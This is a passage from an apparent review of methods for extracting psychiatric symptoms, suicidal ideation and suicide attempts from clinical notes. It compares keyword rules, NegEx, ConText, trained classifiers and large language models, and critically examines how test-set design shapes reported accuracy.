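A keyword system returns every passage that contains a term on its list. If the list includes "hearing voices", "low mood" and "overdose", the system marks all three in the example as present. It therefore reports voices that the patient has denied, and doesn't show that the overdose happened years ago.

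It also misses any symptom that the clinician words differently. In CRIS-CODE, the South London project of Jackson and colleagues, the search term for hallucinations began with "hallucinat", so it would not match "hearing voices". They chose this approach deliberately because they wanted to record symptoms a clinician had named rather than experiences a patient had described, and they expected trained staff to use the standard terms. They acknowledged that the search could miss some symptoms as a result.

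Keyword searches also return false matches when a symptom term is an everyday word. Psychiatrists call thinking "concrete" when it is abnormally literal, but a search for the word also returns concrete floors and patients with "no concrete plans". NIHR Maudsley BRC's *CRIS NLP Applications Library*, the online catalogue of the South London tools, lists both examples. The rule-based and trained systems described next also start from a keyword search, so they miss whatever the search misses.

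### Rules for negation, time and person

NegEx, a short algorithm from Pittsburgh, checks whether a symptom in a note is recorded as absent. After another program has marked the medical terms in a sentence, NegEx removes the punctuation and looks for negation phrases such as "no" or "denies". It then treats a marked term as negated if no more than five words separate it from the phrase, counting any other marked term as one word.

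In the example, "hearing voices" directly follows "denies", so NegEx correctly negates it. With the semicolon gone, only four items separate "denies" from "low mood": "hearing voices" (counted as one), "now", "mother" and "reports". NegEx therefore wrongly negates the low mood too. The overdose is eight items away, so it stays affirmed.

Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, tested NegEx on 1,000 sentences about intensive care patients. It found 77.8% of the findings and diseases that physicians had judged absent, and 84.5% of its negations were correct. Its specificity was 94.5% overall, but 82.5% in the half of the sentences that contained one of its negation phrases. It could not wrongly negate anything in the other half. A cruder program that negated everything after a negation phrase, up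 to the end of the sentence, found 88.3% of the absent findings and diseases, but only 68.4% of its negations were correct.

ConText extends NegEx to cover when a symptom occurred and who had it. By default, it labels every symptom as affirmed, recent and the patient's own. A trigger word changes one of these labels for all the marked terms after it, up to a termination word or the end of the sentence. Some triggers, such as "since" with a date, apply to the terms before them instead.

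The example contains "denies" but none of the words that end a negation, such as "but" or "however", so ConText negates all three items unless another program first splits the sentence at the semicolon. It correctly attributes the low mood and the overdose to the patient. The word "mother" normally makes ConText attribute symptoms to someone else, but "reports" immediately ends that effect.

Timing is harder to classify correctly. ConText's developers were looking for new respiratory illness in emergency departments, and they defined anything that had lasted 14 days or more as historical. If the clinician wrote the note in June, "since March" would make the low mood historical. Psychiatrists diagnose a depressive episode only after about two weeks of symptoms, so this cut-off would label nearly every current episode as historical. The year "2019" on its own matches none of the published time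 patterns, so the overdose keeps the default label of recent.

| System | Hearing voices | Low mood | Overdose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's reading | Absent | Present, current | Past |
| Keyword list | Present | Present | Present |
| NegEx | Absent | Absent | Present |
| ConText, whole sentence | Absent | Absent, historical | Absent, recent |
| ConText, split at the semicolon | Absent | Present, historical | Present, recent |

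Results for ConText follow a similar pattern. Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007), in *ConText*, compared the software's labels with a physician's for 1,620 mentions of medical conditions in 90 emergency reports. Recall and precision were both 97% for negation, but for historical conditions recall was 67% and precision was 74%. Only eight mentions were about someone other than the patient, and ConText found four of them. The physician revised the labels after seeing the software's output, which may have raised the agreement.

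Developers can add patterns for the time expressions that ConText misses, but clinicians keep using new ones. *Two-Stage Extraction of Clinical Course Information From Psychiatric Discharge Summaries* gives three examples of how to record when an illness began: "first psychotic break at age 19", "onset in 2009" and "symptoms dating back to his early twenties". To put all three on one timeline, software also needs the patient's date of birth.

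### Trained classifiers in South London

The South London teams trained a support vector machine on labelled sentences. This classifier converts each sentence into features, mainly the words around the keyword. The CRIS-CODE version also used ConText's output as a feature. Training finds the boundary that best separates sentences labelled positive from those labelled negative, and a new sentence gets the label of the side it falls on. Researchers can discard sentences close to the boundary to raise precision, but this lowers recall.

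The word features ignore word order. In the example, "denies" is just one of the words near "low mood", and whether the classifier treats it as a denial of low mood depends on the sentences it was trained on.

*Negative symptoms in schizophrenia* (Patel, Jayatilleke and colleagues, 2015) describes an early tool built to detect ten negative symptoms, which are losses of normal function such as reduced motivation, speech or emotional expression. Two psychiatrists labelled the training text and agreed on 93.0% of it (kappa 0.85). The team trained the classifier on four-fifths of the labelled text and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had served as the test. Precision ranged from 0.80 for poverty of speech to 0.99 for mutism, and recall from 0.62 for poor motivation to 0.97 for apathy.

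CRIS-CODE extended the approach to 50 symptoms of severe mental illness, with 37,211 labelled mentions. The result usually quoted is its median F1 of 0.88, but the mean was 0.80 because it performed much worse on a few symptoms than on the rest. Agreement between annotators also varied, from a kappa of 0.65 for catatonic syndrome to 1.00 for poor eye contact.

The trained version was more precise than ConText alone (mean precision 83% against 71%) but missed more mentions of symptoms (mean recall 78% against 97%). Mean F1 was almost the same (0.80 with training and 0.79 without), and ConText alone had the higher median F1 (0.91). The trained version suited Jackson and colleagues because they preferred precision, and it reached at least 85% precision for 38 of 43 symptoms, compared with 23 for ConText alone.

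The project dropped four symptoms because it extracted them so poorly: loosening of associations, stereotypy, poor motivation and low mood. Jackson and colleagues thought the keywords were too common in other contexts. Staff write about "motivation" in many ways unrelated to symptoms, and a standard mental state examination mentions mood right next to affect. CRIS-CODE would have extracted nothing from the example sentence, because its hallucination keyword doesn't match "hearing voices", low mood had been dropped, and overdose was not among the 50 symptoms.

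The trust now runs more tools, including one for poor motivation and two for overdoses, but still lists none for low mood. Most of the figures below come from tests on about 100 documents, and most of the kappas from tests on 50.

| Symptom | Annotators' kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunted affect | 1.00 | 100% | 80% |
| Circumstantial speech | 1.00 | 94% | 92% |
| Bad dreams | 1.00 | 89% | 100% |
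| Anxiety | 0.94 | 87% | 97% |
| Agitation | 0.85 | 85% | 79% |
| Aggression | 0.85 | 91% | 75% |
| Concrete thinking | 0.83 | 84% | 41% |

NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Library of production-ready applications* (2026) reports four rounds of testing for a classifier that detects aggression. In the third round, precision was 39% in a sample of 100 documents that the tool had flagged. Every error was a simple denial, such as "nil aggression", which the classifier got wrong despite having been trained on labelled sentences. The same version reached 78% on another sample, possibly because half of it was letters, in which clinicians seem to write fewer such denials. The developers then added a one-line rule that rejected three negated phrases, and precision on flagged documents rose to 90%. Some of the remaining errors concerned another patient's aggression or a general list of symptoms.

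### Instructing and fine-tuning language models

A large language model needs no keyword list. The user gives it the note and a question in ordinary language, called a prompt, and it writes an answer. For the example sentence, the answer to "Does this note mention hallucinations?" should be yes, but the answer to "Is the patient hearing voices now?" should be no. A poorly chosen question can therefore lead to a wrong record even when the model answers it correctly.

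Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on labelled notes to adapt it to the task. A fine-tuned model can take the whole example and return a list of symptoms, the words that support each one, and cues such as "denies" or "2019". Unlike with NegEx, nobody can work out its answer by hand, so users have to rely on tests.

The largest such test, *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* (Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues, 2026), used 2,000 Spanish-language documents from a psychiatric hospital in Manizales, Colombia. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist annotated them for 136 concepts, mostly symptoms and behaviours. The researchers set aside 358 documents for testing and resolved the annotators' disagreements in those. They scored the 109 concepts that had at least three mentions in both the training and the test documents.

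The notes had to stay in a secure environment, so the researchers tested eleven open models that could run there. In the zero-shot test, each model answered a separate yes-or-no question about each concept in each document, without examples. In the few-shot test, the prompt also included up to five phrases that annotators had marked for that concept. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,477 annotated documents. The table gives the macro-F1, the average F1 across concepts, for five of the models.

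| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-8B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-nemo | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-small | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

Across the eleven models, macro-F1 ranged from 0.20 to 0.60 zero-shot, from 0.20 to 0.74 few-shot and from 0.75 to 0.86 after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, most models marked symptoms as present far too often. Aya-8B, for example, had an average recall of 0.89 but an average precision of 0.13. Adding examples to the prompt improved most models' scores but lowered Mistral-nemo's.

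The low zero-shot scores are weak evidence about the best models at the end of 2026, because all eleven models date from early 2025 or before, and Spanish made up only a small part of some models' training text. The gain from fine-tuning also cannot be credited to training alone, because the fine-tuned models listed all the concepts in a document at once instead of answering separate questions.

Frydman-Gani and colleagues also compared the models with an older system that matches hand-checked patterns drawn from the same hospital's notes. The older system had a macro-F1 of 0.85 on the 88 concepts it covers, significantly better than every model without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, six models had a higher average than the older system. It still did better than every fine-tuned model on nine concepts, including cocaine and the local abbreviation for electroconvulsive therapy, which clinicians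 write in only two or three ways. The fine-tuned models all did better than the older system on ten others, such as altered memory, and could detect concepts it had no patterns for.

In the study, 100 concepts reached an F1 above 0.8 with at least one fine-tuned model or the patterns. That count somewhat overstates performance, because it uses the best of twelve systems for each concept, picked by their scores on the same test documents. A hospital would have to choose a system for each concept in advance, and some of those choices would do worse on new notes.

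Speed is another reason to keep patterns. Llama3-70B took 81 seconds to answer one question about 100 documents on a machine with four graphics processors. At that rate, asking about 109 concepts in a million documents would take almost three years. Fine-tuned models that list every concept in one pass avoid most of the rereading that separate questions require.

*Real‑World Clinical Characterization of Major Depressive Disorder and Treatment‑Resistant Depression*, a study at two hospitals, also supports combining methods. Its language-processing system initially had an average recall of 72.3%, ranging from 10% to 100% across concepts. After the researchers added rules to correct and reconcile the output, average recall rose to 98.1%, and average precision was 96.6%.

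### Training on invented notes

A model fine-tuned on real notes may reproduce parts of them, so hospitals can't safely publish it. Frydman-Gani and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a model only on invented text. They took short phrases that annotators had marked in real notes, checked that none could identify a patient, and asked Llama3-70B to write clinical sentences around them. They combined 3,440 of these sentences with 300 about physical health or other matters and grouped them into 1,223 short documents.

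Llama3-70B often added symptoms that it had not been asked to include, and these had no labels. The researchers labelled them with the older pattern system, which raised the number of labels from 3,440 to 5,427. Mistral-small, trained with the extra labels, reached a macro-F1 of 0.79 on the real test notes. Without them it reached 0.49, probably because the unlabelled symptoms had trained it to miss symptoms that were present.

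The new model may have learned to miss some of the symptoms that the pattern system misses, but it had higher recall on 30 of the 88 shared concepts and recognised wording such as "bathed the other day" as a sign of poor hygiene. More invented text would probably add little, since 750 documents were enough for an F1 of 0.78. A more serious limitation is that the researchers did not ask Llama3-70B for denials, past symptoms or symptoms of relatives, so the training text does not systematically cover the distinctions that make the example sentence difficult.

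### How much the prompt matters

Fine-tuning a model requires many labelled notes, while changing a prompt requires only enough to test it. *clickBrick prompt engineering* (Verhees, Huth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the prompt's wording matters, using admission notes from a psychiatric ward in Dresden. Two psychiatrists and a trained research assistant independently rated 100 cases for 12 groups of symptoms, such as depression, mania, anxiety and suicidality. They settled differences by majority vote or discussion.

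The researchers began each prompt with a plain question, such as whether the patient shows symptoms of depression. They then added a role ("You are an experienced psychiatrist"), a definition of the symptom, labelled examples and an instruction to reason step by step. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which gives 50% to a model that always answers no.

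With Llama-3.1-70B, balanced accuracy averaged 56.2% for the worst prompt in each symptom group and 82.8% for the best. That gap overstates how much wording would matter in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately filled some prompts with typing errors, and these were the worst in five of the 12 groups. The plain question averaged 76.4%, so careful wording added about six points on average, and 23 points for sleep problems. With GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model trained to reason, the best prompt beat the plain question only for depression.

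No single prompt was best for every symptom group. Asking Llama to reason step by step worked best in seven groups, but a prompt with three examples did better for aggression and self-harm, and the plain question was best for suicidality. A more elaborate reasoning prompt, which had done well in earlier research, was the worst in three groups. A team therefore needs to test prompts separately for each symptom, preferably choosing them on one set of notes and scoring them on another. Verhees and colleagues chose and scored their prompts on the same 100 cases, so their best scores are probably a little too high.

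They also tested whether extraction that matched the raters better would help predict diagnosis. A simple classifier used the 12 yes-or-no answers to predict the discharge diagnosis in 2,520 cases. Its balanced accuracy was 71.9% with the answers from Llama's worst prompts and 76.2% with those from its best. This improvement was much smaller than the difference in extraction performance.

### Why some symptoms are harder

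The best scores in the Dresden study ranged from 71% for negative symptoms to 94% for mania. Differences of this size appear in all the large evaluations, and they have three recurring causes.

Rare symptoms give a model fewer examples to learn from. In the Spanish study, fine-tuned models did better on concepts that were more common in the training notes, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.55. But consistent wording can make up for rarity. All the models scored at least 0.89 on "hypothymia", a technical term for lowered mood, although it was rare in the training notes. CRIS-CODE had failed on low mood because "mood" is such an ordinary word. Broad concepts such as "adverse effects" and "poor response to psychotropic medications" remained difficult because clinicians can describe them in so many ways.

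Models also do worse where clinicians disagree. In the Spanish study, the correlation between annotators' kappa and the fine-tuned models' F1 was between 0.46 and 0.61. The Dresden results show a similar relationship, with raters' kappa ranging from 0.18 for self-endangerment to 0.73 for aggression and suicidality. Vague text may be hard for both people and models, but less reliable labels may also explain some of the low scores.

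Some signs that a clinician observes directly are easier to extract than feelings that a patient reports. Examples are poor eye contact and mutism, which have short and fairly fixed names. Irritability is also partly an observation, yet it had one of the lowest kappas in CRIS-CODE. The Dresden models had to assess negative symptoms as a group, which may mean inferring them from remarks about speech, expression and activity. The South London tools searched for negative symptoms one named sign at a time, and most did well.

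These differences affect how researchers should average the results. Macro-F1 gives every symptom equal weight. Micro-F1 pools the counts for all symptoms before calculating a single value:

micro-F1 = 2 × all TP / (2 × all TP + all FP + all FN)

Suppose notes mention insomnia 90 times, and a system finds 81 of the mentions and raises 9 false alarms. Its F1 for insomnia is 0.90. The notes mention echolalia, the repetition of other people's words, four times, and the system finds one mention and raises one false alarm. Its F1 for echolalia is 0.33. The macro-F1 is 0.62, but the micro-F1 is 0.88 because insomnia accounts for almost all the mentions. The gap is smaller for the model trained on invented notes, which has a macro-F1 of 0.79 and a micro-F1 of 0.85.

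Micro-F1 better reflects the total number of errors in a large set of notes, while macro-F1 better reflects whether a system can handle uncommon symptoms. Macro-F1 is also less stable. If a concept has only three test mentions, missing one lowers a perfect F1 to 0.80. For readers interested in a particular symptom, the most useful figures are that symptom's own score and the number of mentions behind it.

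### What the annotators agreed to count

F1 measures how well a tool agrees with annotators about the text, and the annotators' definitions may differ from the user's. The South London tools do not separate past from present symptoms, so the correct label for "no longer agitated" is positive for agitation. In the Spanish study, finding any mention of a symptom counts as correct, whether or not the patient has it, so "denies hearing voices" counts as a mention of hearing voices. Frydman-Gani and colleagues warn against treating the unprocessed output as a list of current symptoms. However, they also trained the models on real notes to mark negation, time and family history, so that later software could use these cues.

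Counting mentions of a symptom can mislead when a form or local rule requires staff to cover the topic. In *Assisting Screening of Adolescent Depression With Large Language Models as Symptom Detectors*, a model found sleep problems in 396 notes, almost as many as the 411 in which it found feeling down. The paper suggests that sleep may be over-represented because clinicians had to write about it even when there was no problem.

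A system can keep more of these distinctions if it has labels for them. The model in *High-Throughput Phenotyping of the Symptoms of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* labels passages from memory clinic notes as impaired, intact or no information, whereas Verhees and colleagues counted unmentioned symptoms as absent.

F1 also doesn't account for text that was not included in the test. CRIS-CODE found at least one symptom in 87% of the patients with severe mental illness whose discharge summaries it processed. Some of the other 13% may have had symptoms that their doctors described in unlisted words or recorded in a different document. About a third of the files that staff had uploaded to the database were scanned images, which the software could not read.

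Patel and colleagues compared their tool's output with later hospital admissions among 7,678 patients with schizophrenia. Those with at least two recorded negative symptoms had 24% higher odds of a hospital admission in the following year, after adjustment for age, sex, other symptoms and social circumstances. This suggests that the extracted symptoms are related to how ill the patients were. The association could also partly reflect longer records, since patients who use services more give clinicians more chances to record symptoms. The study had no interview ratings of negative symptoms, so it could not show whether the tool was right about any particular patient.

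## Finding documented suicidal thoughts and attempts

Clinicians tend to write about a symptom when the patient has it. But psychiatric staff routinely have to ask about suicidal ideation and record the answer, so a search for "suicidal" returns many notes saying the patient had none. Other answers are less clear. Wiest, Verhees and colleagues (2024) give examples from a German ward in *Detection of suicidality from medical text using privacy-preserving large language models*. A doctor there might write that suicidal intent was "not clearly ruled out", or that the patient had a wish to be dead, wording that a search for "suicidal" would miss.

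A suicide attempt mentioned in a note may have happened years earlier. An overdose in 2009 stays in the patient's history, and staff may repeat it in every later note. Forms also mention suicide attempts in wording that gives no information about the patient. In *Identifying Suicide Ideation and Suicidal Attempts in a Psychiatric Clinical Research Database*, Fernandes, Dutta and colleagues (2018) found many examples in South London records, including headings such as "Past suicide attempts" and questions such as "Have you ever attempted suicide?"

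Intent is harder still to establish, because an overdose counts as a suicide attempt only if the person meant to die, at least in part, and the note may not make that clear. One patient in the South London records said that she wanted to die but that her overdose was not a suicide attempt. Another had cut himself to relieve stress. Because one note can describe several such events, Huang (2024) labelled 500 psychiatric evaluation notes separately for suicidal ideation, suicide attempts, self-injury without suicidal intent and exposure to another person's suicide. In *Detection of Personal and Family History of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, Adekkanattu, Furmanchuk and colleagues (2024) likewise separated the patient's own history from the family's.

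A single yes-or-no label gives resolved suicidal ideation from years ago the same value as an active plan, as Saha and Edgcomb (2026) point out in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*. They suggest having the model rate each note from −3 to +3 instead, which helps with ambiguous wording and lets users move the cut-off. But the scale measures how strong the evidence is, so timing and intent need separate labels. For example, if the question is whether the note documents an attempt, a well-described overdose from 2009 should still be rated +3.

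### Rules and a trained classifier in South London

Fernandes and colleagues built one tool for ideation and another for attempts, and tested both on individual mentions in the text. The ideation tool searches for sentences containing words that begin with "suicid" and "ideat", then checks them against two lists of negating phrases. The first author and a senior psychiatrist labelled 500 such mentions and judged 302 to be genuine ideation. The tool found 265 of these and wrongly flagged 24 others, for a sensitivity of 87.8% and a positive predictive value of 91.7%.

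Clinicians describe attempts in more varied ways, so the second tool starts from a long list of terms and passes each match to a support vector machine. In a trial on 100 mentions, the classifier had a sensitivity of 98.3% but a positive predictive value of 66.7%, largely because it classified headings and questionnaire items as attempts. Fernandes and colleagues added hand-written rules to filter these out. On 500 test mentions, the combined tool found 381 of the 388 real attempts and wrongly flagged 79 other mentions, for a sensitivity of 98.2% and a positive predictive value of 82.8%.

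These figures make the tool look better than it is. Since 388 of the 500 mentions were real attempts, a program that accepted every mention would have had a sensitivity of 100% and a positive predictive value of 77.6%. The tool accepted 460 of the 500 and rejected only 33 of the 112 mentions that were not attempts, a specificity of 29%. Fernandes and colleagues wrote the filter after studying 500 of the classifier's outputs, and they do not say whether these were separate from the test mentions. If the two sets overlapped, the tool's positive predictive value of 82.8% is too high.

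Kappa shows the weakness more clearly. Calculated from the published counts, the ideation tool's kappa with the reference labels is 0.75, not far below the 0.85 that the three human raters reached among themselves. For attempts, the tool's kappa is 0.36, compared with 0.86 among the raters. Unlike the raters, the tool mostly could not tell a real attempt from an empty heading or a denial.

Both tools aim to find patients who have ever had suicidal ideation or an attempt recorded, so neither distinguishes past from current cases. They found more patients than the trust's tick-box risk forms did, and the attempt tool also found more than diagnostic codes did. Some of the extra patients will be false positives.

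### Llama-2 on 100 German admission notes

Wiest and colleagues took 100 random admission notes from an acute psychiatric ward in Dresden, without preselecting them by keyword, and scored each note as a whole. A resident and a consultant psychiatrist agreed on whether each patient was suicidal, which included thoughts, plans and any attempt identified by the time of admission. The researchers tested three versions of Llama-2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, with five prompts each.

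The best combination was a model version adapted to German, with three worked examples in the prompt. Its accuracy was 87.5%, its sensitivity 83.0% and its specificity 91.8%. The same model had a sensitivity of 42.6% without examples and 17.0% when it first had to explain its reasoning. Wiest and colleagues chose the best of 15 combinations using the same notes they scored it on, so its scores, like the best ones in the later Dresden study, are probably a little too high.

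The small number of suicidal patients is a bigger problem. The percentages fit a test in which the model found 39 of 47 positive notes and correctly rejected 45 of 49 negative ones, which would leave four notes unscored. A 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity, by Wilson's method, uses the proportion found (p = 39/47 = 0.830), the number of positive notes (n = 47) and z = 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

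= (0.871 ± 0.115) / 1.082

= 0.70 to 0.91

The model might therefore miss anywhere from fewer than one in ten suicidal patients to three in ten. The negative notes don't narrow this range, because sensitivity is calculated only from the positive ones. Narrowing it to about five percentage points either way would take about 217 positive notes, or around 440 admissions to this ward.

Wiest and colleagues want a sensitivity close to 100% before anyone uses such a tool to detect suicide risk in the clinic. A test of this size couldn't have demonstrated that, because even if the model had found all 47, the lower limit of the confidence interval would have been 92%.

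### Newer models on real notes

The largest recent test, *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* (Edgcomb, 2026), covers 3,828 children and adolescents in Southern California and includes each child's most recent emergency visit related to mental health. Two trained annotators labelled every visit using the notes and structured data, with a kappa of 0.93, and child psychiatrists settled the disagreements. Suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts, preparations for an attempt or self-injury featured in 46% of the visits. This was the natural rate among the eligible children, as the sample was not enriched with extra cases.

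The study used 724 visits to develop the text methods and the other 3,104 to compare them. Llama 3.3 scored every note from −3 to +3, and each visit took the highest score among its notes.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic codes and the recorded reason for the visit | 0.865 |
| The same, plus nurses' suicide screening | 0.935 |
| All structured data | 0.965 |
| Notes read by Llama 3.3 | 0.962 |
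| All structured data and Llama 3.3 | 0.977 |

Notes worked much better than codes, but no better than the full structured record, which included answers to a standard suicide screening questionnaire. A hospital where nurses reliably complete such a questionnaire may gain little from reading the notes by machine for this purpose. The main label combines ideation, attempts and self-injury without suicidal intent, so an AUC of 0.977 does not show that the system can tell them apart.

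Kormilitzin (2026) tested how well language models identify when self-harm happened, using notes from the English health service. Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, was given instructions but no further training. Its precision and recall were both 0.92 for notes that mentioned self-harm. For recent self-harm, meaning within 90 days, recall fell to 0.75 and precision to 0.84. Experts had labelled only 51 test notes as recent self-harm, so the confidence interval for that recall is wide, from about 0.61 to 0.84. Even so, the drop is consistent with self-harm being easier to find than to date. Averaged over all categories, Gemma 3 had an F1 of 0.88, slightly above the 0.85 of RoBERTa, a much smaller language model trained on labelled notes.

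Like the models in the Spanish study, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 were released in early 2025 or earlier, so the best models at the end of 2026 may do better.

A system can also score highly when it doesn't have to determine when suicidal thoughts occurred. In *Natural language processing to identify suicidal ideation and anhedonia*, Vance, Way and colleagues (2025), working for the health data company Holmusk, trained a model on notes from a Texas mental health network. They found text by keyword, and mental health clinicians labelled the sentences without separating current from past ideation. On 1,016 validation notes, F1 was 0.95 for ideation with a plan or intent and 0.89 for ideation without one. The eight annotators began with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.47 and reached 0.80 on a second set of sentences after training and discussion.

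With the model's help, Vance and colleagues increased the share of patients with depression who had data on suicidality from 71.4% to 81.9%. By their method, this includes patients whose records showed that suicidal ideation was absent. Yet their discussion treats the 82% as patients with suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compares it with a lifetime rate of 37.7% for ideation in earlier research, and suggests that their patients may have been more severely ill. A simpler explanation is that the records of many of the 82% showed only that they had denied being suicidal.

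### Diagnostic codes as the reference

*Automated detection and prediction of suicidal behavior from clinical notes* (September 2025) used diagnostic codes as the reference label. The researchers selected patients from a Florida health system who had a code for a suicide attempt or intentional self-harm, and matched each to two patients without such a code. For the detection task, they joined each patient's notes from within 24 hours of the event into one text. A neural network trained on patients from 2015 to 2019 classified 380 cases and 696 controls from 2020 and 2021 with an AUC of 0.99, a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.93.

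In the prediction task, which used notes written one to six months before the event, the AUC was 0.81 to 0.82 and recall was no higher than 0.56.

Two medical students, who did not know the codes, also read the notes of 400 patients. They found no documented self-harm in 39 of the 200 patients who had a code, and found it in two of the 200 who did not. The network's output matched the students' reading for only five of the 39 and repeated the error in the code for the other 34.

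The study reports an AUC of about 0.95 and a specificity of about 0.94 against the students' reading. That specificity is hard to reconcile with the 34 errors. The students labelled 237 patients as having no self-harm, and 34 false alarms among them would put specificity at 0.86 at most. The researchers may have calculated the figures on different sets of records.

The accuracy of diagnostic codes can also change over time. *Enhancing Suicide Attempt Risk Prediction Models with Temporal Clinical Note Features*, a study from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, cites earlier work there in which only 58% of suicide attempt codes were correct under the ninth revision of the international code list, a far lower share than under the tenth. A system trained on the older codes would have learned from many more false cases.

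### How the choice of test cases changes the score

The studies differ so much in what they scored, and on whom, that their results cannot be ranked.

| Study | Unit | Test cases | Source of labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues, ideation | Mention | 500 keyword matches, 60% positive | First author and psychiatrist | Sensitivity 88%, precision 92% |
| Fernandes and colleagues, attempts | Mention | 500 keyword matches, 78% positive | First author and psychiatrist | Sensitivity 98%, precision 83% |
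| Wiest and colleagues | Note | 100 random admissions, about half positive | Two psychiatric doctors | Sensitivity 83%, specificity 92% |
| Vance and colleagues | Sentence | Text from 1,016 notes, found by keyword | Mental health clinicians | F1 0.95 with plan or intent, 0.89 without |
| *Automated detection and prediction* | Patient | 380 coded cases, 696 matched controls | Diagnostic codes | AUC 0.99 |
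| Edgcomb | Visit | 3,104 eligible visits | Annotators, with psychiatrists for disputes | AUC 0.96 from notes |
| Kormilitzin | Note | Notes that a smaller model had flagged | Experts | Recall 0.92 for any self-harm, 0.75 for recent |

An invented example shows how much a system's measured accuracy can depend on the test set. Suppose that 200 of a hospital's 10,000 notes document current suicidal ideation, 160 with the phrase "suicidal ideation" and 40 in other words. Another 300 notes contain the phrase only in a denial or a reference to the past, and the remaining 9,500 don't mention suicide. A system searches for the phrase and then classifies the matches. It correctly flags 150 of the 160 notes that use the phrase for current ideation, misses the 40 that use other words, and wrongly flags 60 of the 300 denials and past references.

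| Test set | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 notes | 75% | 99.4% | 71% | 0.73 |
| The 460 notes containing the phrase | 94% | 80% | 71% | 0.81 |
| The 200 positive notes and 200 that don't mention suicide | 75% | 100% | 100% | 0.86 |

The system is the same in every row. Testing it only on notes that contain the phrase leaves out the 40 it can never find, which raises its measured sensitivity. Precision stays at 71% because the system flags nothing outside those notes. The precision that Fernandes and colleagues report should therefore roughly hold across the South London records, if their 500 mentions were typical. Their sensitivity, however, applies only to text containing their search terms.

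In the last row, precision is perfect because the test leaves out every note that could cause a false positive. The Florida study comes closer to this design. Its controls were general hospital patients, and the most informative words for one of its simpler models included "ed", for emergency department, and three terms from the Baker Act, the Florida law that allows emergency psychiatric detention. These terms separate self-harm patients from most other hospital patients. They would be much less useful in a psychiatric emergency department, where a detained patient may not have harmed themselves.

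The researchers acknowledge that matching two controls to each case may have inflated the accuracy they reported. With the same recall and specificity, precision would be about 19% if one patient in 100 had harmed themselves, instead of one in three.

Similarly, checking only the patients whom a system ranks highest shows how many of them are true cases, but not how many cases the system ranked too low for anyone to check.

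### Counting, research and audit

None of these studies scored another clinician's reading of the test notes against the same reference labels, so agreement between annotators is the nearest substitute for a clinician's score. The Florida network mainly learned to reproduce codes, while the studies by Edgcomb and by Fernandes and colleagues treated codes as a competing method and found that the codes missed patients. The clinicians who made the labels were reading records, and no study compared a system with a clinician who assessed the patient for the study.

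Within those limits, counting documented cases is a reasonable use, because researchers can correct a count for errors of known size:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the best Llama-2 model flagged 20% of the notes on another ward, the corrected estimate would be 0.118 / 0.748, or about 16%. The correction works only if sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new ward, so someone has to label a sample of notes there to check.

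The results also support using these tools to build research cohorts, especially if people check the flagged records. In the South London attempt data, they would discard about one flag in six. Wiest and colleagues suggest that finding 80% of cases might be enough for research, but that depends on which patients the tool misses. If it recognises only standard phrases, it will miss patients whose clinicians write differently, and those patients may come disproportionately from particular clinics or professions.

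Auditing records is perhaps the safest use of automated reading. A hospital can use it to look for documented attempts that have no code, or for codes with no supporting note, like the 39 in Florida. A person reads each flagged record, so a false alarm takes a few minutes to dismiss.

Deciding who is in danger requires more than finding documented suicidal thoughts and attempts. When a system detects "took 40 tablets, wanted to die", a clinician has already heard it and written it down. The alert may help a colleague who hasn't read that note, but somebody still has to find out whether the patient wants to die now, has a plan and has the means to carry it out. The system also can't detect ideation that the clinician didn't record. In the veterans' clinic described earlier, a system that read the psychiatrists' notes without error would have found only 40% of the patients who reported ideation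 on the questionnaire.

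## Comparing systems and clinicians on the same patients' symptoms

For a 2016 text-processing competition, two psychiatrists read 541 psychiatric evaluation notes and rated the severity of problems such as substance misuse, eating disorders and mania from 0 to 3. They disagreed on about 40% of the notes, and a third annotator settled the differences. Karystianis, Nevado and colleagues (2017) reported in *Automatic mining of symptom severity from psychiatric evaluation notes* that their rule-based system scored 80.1% on 216 notes that were not used to develop it.

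That score is hard to interpret without a psychiatrist's score for comparison. If the third annotator always sided with one of the first two, each psychiatrist would have matched the final rating on about 80% of the notes on average. But the competition's measure took account of how far off each answer was, so the 80% figure is not comparable with the competition score.

### What a fair comparison needs

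Clinicians and the system should get the same material, because a clinician who has watched the patient on video knows things that a transcript leaves out. Each clinician should rate alone, without seeing the system's answers. The reference ratings should come from someone else, such as a separate panel or the patient, because judging clinicians against their own ratings would hide their errors. The clinicians should also resemble those who assess patients in practice, because researchers who have practised a rating scale together will probably agree more than two doctors on a ward.

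Researchers also need to decide in advance how much worse than a clinician the system can be and still count as equally good. Without this margin, a system can seem as good as a clinician just because the study included too few notes to detect a significant difference.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned most of these conditions into a procedure. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The researchers leave out one person and check, item by item, whether the model or that person comes closer to the remaining people. Suppose three psychiatrists rate a note 4, 4 and 5, and the model rates it 4. With the third psychiatrist left out, the model wins that note. Over all the notes, the model beats the third psychiatrist if

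share of notes where the model wins or ties > share where the psychiatrist wins or ties − margin

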